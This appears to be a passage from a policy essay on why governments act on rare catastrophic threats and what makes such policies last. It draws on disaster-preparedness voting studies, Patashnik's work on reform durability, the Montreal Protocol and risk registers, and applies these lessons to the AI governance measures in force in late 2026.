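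Mythos produced a quicker response, although it mainly showed what a model could do. The June order emphasised defence. It directed agencies to strengthen their networks and explicitly ruled out interpreting the voluntary reviews as a licensing system. Later that week, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, export controls took Mythos and Fable offline. These controls were a real restraint, but the government lifted them after two weeks.

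Several smaller alarms may also add up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Kahn and Forlini, doubted that the July break-in would lead to regulation by itself but thought its timing, so soon after Mythos, mattered. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that people instead get used to each new incident. The months since July support Ó hÉigeartaigh a little better. In late September, Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement in Congress on what to do, but in December Hashim and colleagues found that politicians' vague calls for action had turned into detailed bills.

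None of those bills had passed, but it is too early to count that as a failure. Less than five months had gone by since the Hugging Face disclosure, and the Montreal Protocol took 28 months. The incidents have probably led lawmakers to draft more laws than the sceptics predicted, but so far they have not led to more binding limits in the United States than the sceptics predicted.

### How far the comparison can go

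Fourteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, especially when the causes occur together. Every case with a rival in the table involved a weapon or a technology with military uses, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the rival from the effect of the technology's value. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. American operators' experience after Three Mile Island shaped the industry's response to Chernobyl, and South Korea learnt from MERS before Covid-19.

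The choice of cases probably makes events look better at prompting action than they are. People remember Chernobyl and Sputnik partly because governments reacted to them, while an alarm that everybody ignored may leave nothing to study. The neglected threats in the table only partly correct for this, because scientists had at least written about them. Several entries in the table, such as the cost to powerful interests, are also judgements by people who already know how the case ended.

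Nuclear comparisons need extra care because they are so common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works point to large differences between the two technologies: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to track than uranium. There was also only one early nuclear age, so nobody can test how a different policy would have turned out.

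Hatz still finds the comparison useful for showing what is likely to fail and for getting people to take ambitious proposals seriously. But even failures can be hard to interpret. One work in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and advises against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. The advice is sensible, but Stalin was already set on having his own bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

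## What made action last

Once a government has acted on a rare threat, it has to keep paying for protection through years when nothing happens. Politicians often assume that voters will not reward them for this. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, and the programmes that lasted were usually sustained by something other than voters' gratitude.

### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

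*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

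Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for work such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, the study cannot show whether voters are indifferent to prevention or simply like receiving payments.

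They also estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles cut disaster damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

A levee keeps working for years but slowly wears out, and the money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 per cent wear and 4 per cent interest a year, which makes the benefit in each four-year term worth about two-thirds of the benefit in the term before. The benefits over all future terms add up to about $15 per dollar spent.

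The margin of error is wide. Repeating the calculation at either end of the 95 per cent range gives about $3 and $27, though even $3 of avoided damage is a good return on a dollar. The $15 is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on its list would probably achieve less.

### What voters say they want

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) objects that election results do not measure what voters want, because many voters never hear what the government spent on prevention. The researchers surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weights instead of random samples. They told respondents that spending more might require higher taxes. Asked which should have priority, 69 per cent chose prevention and 20 per cent chose relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little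 trust in government also put prevention first, though these groups were almost evenly divided on whether to spend more on it.

Respondents also judged imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention increased the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with only 1.5 points for spending more on relief. Reading arguments for relief weakened support for prevention only slightly.

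Because survey answers commit people to nothing, Gilens and colleagues also examined 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82 per cent of the 11, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. One more defeat would have reversed that comparison, so the safest conclusion is that voters approve prevention about as often as other proposals. Legislatures also chose which measures to put on the ballot, sometimes just after a disaster.

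In 2006, California voters approved about $4 billion in borrowing for flood control, with 64 per cent in favour. Gilens and colleagues note that a poll two weeks earlier had found 60 per cent support among people with an opinion, which suggests that people vote as they tell pollsters they will. Healy and Malhotra, who cite the same vote, note that experts had warned about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina, but large-scale action came only afterwards.

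They also report that interest in flood defences faded quickly in New Orleans after Katrina flooded the city. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent named them as their top concern. The change in the question exaggerates the fall but probably does not explain all of it.

Information about what preparedness achieves modestly increases support for it. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who received no extra information gave preparedness an average of $44 million. Others first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, yet they gave it only about $5 million more. Living through a disaster made no consistent difference, whether measured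 by people's own reports or by county records.

Bechtel and Mannino treat these results as a sign of public reluctance, while Gilens and colleagues see strong support in the same numbers. Actual spending favours Gilens and colleagues' interpretation. From 1985 to 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so a nearly even split would have been a very large shift towards prevention.

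Politicians seem to misjudge how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they responded less to voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. Legislators typically believe the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

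### Reconciling the studies

The findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom notice it. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, every respondent knew what the imaginary governor had done. In a real county, people who receive a relief payment can see that it came from the government, but few know who paid for a stronger levee. Legislators who expect no reward for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it and don't reward it.

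Project Impact, a programme from the late 1990s, offers some support for this explanation. It gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote was 1.9 per cent more favourable to the Democrats, the president's party, in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. They also found that voters did not reward even the largest preparedness projects, so size alone does not make a project visible.

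Neither study found that voters punish prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short, who co-authored the survey, thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and is clearly explained. The Covid-19 response often lacked bipartisan support. All these studies concern familiar disasters such as floods and epidemics, and people may feel differently about a catastrophe that has never happened.

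A politician can therefore probably fund prevention safely but has little to lose by cutting it later, so it matters who else would resist the cut.

### What protects a policy

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that reforms lasted when they broke up the arrangements that had supported the old policy and gave new groups a reason to defend the new one.

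Airline deregulation is his clearest example of a lasting reform. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition and scheduled the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected established airlines. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) explains that new airlines appeared and companies invested in route networks that made sense only under the new rules. Some of the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, so many of the old system's defenders were gone by the time anyone might have wanted it back.

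The 1986 tax reform removed many special exemptions but left Congress's way of writing tax law unchanged. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform, according to Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book. Similarly, Congress cut farm subsidies in 1996 and restored much of the money by 2002, after crop prices had fallen.

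Congress seldom abolishes a programme outright. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) cites research that found a federal spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or roughly 10 per cent over the decade. The risk is higher when the party balance in Congress differs from the one that created the programme. More often, later decisions erode a programme, and they can strip the original law of effect without repealing it.

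Patashnik's research and the cases of catastrophic threats suggest four features that protect a policy:

- **A permanent agency.** Its staff request money every year and notice when a rule is weakening.
- **A legal duty with a measurable target.** Outsiders can see whether the government is meeting it. This feature comes mainly from the asteroid and ozone cases, not from Patashnik.
- **Organised beneficiaries.** The public gains too little per person to organise, so the defenders are usually companies, laboratories or local governments that receive money or business from the policy.
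- **Private investment that adapts.** Companies that have spent money to suit the new rules would lose some of it if the rules disappeared.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Permanent agency | Measurable legal target | Organised defenders | Adapted private investment | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Armed forces, laboratories | Some | The arsenal |
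| NASA after Sputnik | Yes | No | Contractors, scientists | Some | The agency, with a smaller share of the budget |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three staff from 2006 | No | Few | None | The treaty, though the Soviet Union broke it |
| Chernobyl conventions | Yes | No | Neighbouring countries | None | The duty to warn |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Makers of substitutes | Yes | The limits, which governments tightened |
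| Asteroid search | Yes | Yes | Laboratories, spacecraft builders | Some | The search, with more money |
| Solar-storm standards | Yes | Yes | The regulator | Yes | The standards |
| American pandemic grants and stockpiles | Yes | No | Health departments, vaccine companies | Little | The agencies, with smaller grants |
| White House pandemic office | In law | No | Few | None | The legal mandate, with almost no staff |

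The Montreal Protocol has all four features and the best record. Companies that built factories for CFC substitutes would have lost sales if cheap CFCs had returned, so each stage of the phase-out created support for the next. The solar-storm standards work similarly on a smaller scale, because a grid company that has already checked its transformers and recovered the cost from customers would gain little from repeal.

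Agencies usually survive, but they are much less likely to keep their funding, as the histories of NASA and the pandemic programmes show. *Quest for durability*, a book on climate policy, defines a durable policy as one that both endures and remains influential for a long time. The White House pandemic office still exists in law, but by 2025 it could hardly be called influential.

A measurable target seems to help secure funding, although the target for finding asteroids brought in no money for five years. Supporters of the search could show how far NASA was from its goal, whereas nobody can put a percentage on how prepared a country is for a pandemic.

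Relying on organised defenders also has a drawback, because they defend the parts of a programme that pay them. In the asteroid programme, spacecraft gained far more than ground telescopes did.

These scores are rough. A surviving agency is partly a result of durability as well as a cause. The ozone treaty may also have lasted because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could find replacements, in which case any reasonable design might have worked. The number of countries with a stake also matters for treaties, and Patashnik's research on American domestic reforms offers little evidence about that.

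### Threats that drop off the register

Usually no agency becomes responsible for a threat until the government officially lists it. Many governments keep a register that ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and harm. For years, the British national risk assessment covered only the next two years and left out events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Such limits keep the list manageable, but they can exclude unlikely threats with high expected losses.

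The chance of an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre wide is about 1 in 540,000 a year, which is below the limit even when counted over two years. The chance of a magnitude-7 volcanic eruption, about 1 in 550 a year, is well above it. The limit does not depend on the number of deaths, so it can exclude an event that would kill billions and include one that would kill dozens.

The short horizon creates a separate problem for new technologies. Suppose a technology will be harmless for three years and then carry a 1 per cent risk of disaster every year. A two-year assessment would put its risk at zero, even though writing a law and training inspectors may take more than three years. Britain has since extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards but kept it at two years for deliberate attacks.

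Planning by response capability is meant to avoid these cut-offs. Officials start with what they would have to do in an emergency, such as feed a city, restore power or treat thousands of patients, and then build the capacity to do it whatever the cause. If twenty unrelated disasters could each stop food imports, and each had a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening in a given year, a register that excluded risks below 1 in 100,000 a year would list none of them. Yet the chance of at least one happening that year would be about 1 in 10,000, and a food reserve would help with any of them.

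Capability planning also makes protection last longer, because floods and ordinary blackouts give officials regular reasons to use and maintain the same equipment. But it mostly prepares governments to respond to disasters rather than prevent them. Food reserves do not help detect asteroids, and emergency generators do not stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Preventing a particular disaster still requires someone to study that threat, so capability planning can supplement a risk register but not replace it.

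### How secure the AI measures are

Most of the American measures in force in early December 2026 would be easy to undo.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who could end it | Who would probably resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-release reviews | Executive order, voluntary | The president | Safety groups, some members of Congress |
| White House accord and audits | Voluntary agreement | Each company, for itself | Auditors, if the work becomes regular |
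| CAISI | Commerce Department decision | The commerce secretary | Its staff, companies that value its tests |
| British AI Security Institute | Government decision | Ministers | Its staff, some MPs |
| California and New York laws | State statutes | State legislatures; Congress could override them | State officials, safety groups |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU law | The European Parliament and member governments | EU regulators, safety groups |

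President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in a day, and a successor could revoke Trump's just as quickly. The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline rested on a statute, but that law lets officials decide when to use it, and they lifted the controls after two weeks. The EU rules are the most secure because changing them requires new legislation. They also impose legal duties and have a regulator, although nobody has measured how much those duties reduce the risk of catastrophe.

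None of the AI measures yet has defenders as strong as the makers of CFC substitutes. Auditors might become strong defenders if companies have to hire them every year. Insurers might too if developers become liable for what their models do, because an insurer would want proof that a model was safe before covering it. For now, private investment mostly works against restraint, because investors have put enormous sums into AI development under light rules, and the more they invest, the more they would lose from strict ones.

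Patashnik and Zelizer's work suggests some difficulties for the bills in Congress. Laws that pass narrowly are more likely to change later, and laws passed when one party controls both Congress and the White House tend to keep their original form longer. Any federal AI law in 2027 would need approval from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Wide support from both parties could partly make up for this, but it wouldn't guarantee that the law lasts. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand health cover for the elderly, then repealed the law about a year later after a revolt over its cost and false claims about who would pay. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that party polarisation has made laws harder to protect after they pass.

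Delaying a law's benefits is another risk. The American old-age pension scheme, Social Security, began collecting taxes in 1937 but was not due to pay regular pensions until 1942. It was losing support to a separate scheme of aid for the elderly poor, which paid benefits immediately, and in 1939 Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would give developers that long to lobby against the rules before anyone could see them working. Opponents of a law passed after an alarm can also argue that the danger is over, especially if the next year or two are quiet.

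### When a mistake lasts

The features that help a good policy last work just as well for a bad one. The Civil Aeronautics Board was a permanent agency with powerful beneficiaries, and it shielded airlines from competition for forty years. The American missile build-up continued after satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead. The programmes that followed the anthrax letters also lasted, and in 2020 the national stockpile's plan still focused far more on anthrax than on new infectious diseases.

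The danger is greater for AI because the technology changes quickly and there is no agreed test for loss of control. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations will miss some of them. A compulsory safety test could also become outdated, and auditors who had built a business on it would have a reason to keep it. Large AI companies might also defend costly rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

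One remedy is an expiry date, which forces legislators to decide again whether to keep a law. This suits emergency powers, but it lets opponents end a sound law by blocking its renewal. The Montreal Protocol is a better model for rules that need to last. Its basic duties have no end date, but governments can adjust the limits after regular reviews. The European Commission can already change the EU's computing threshold without a new law.

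An AI law could also state in advance which test results would tighten a rule and which would relax it, much as Russell Alexander wanted for the swine flu vaccine. But regular reviews also give industry repeated chances to weaken the rules, as American farmers did with methyl bromide.
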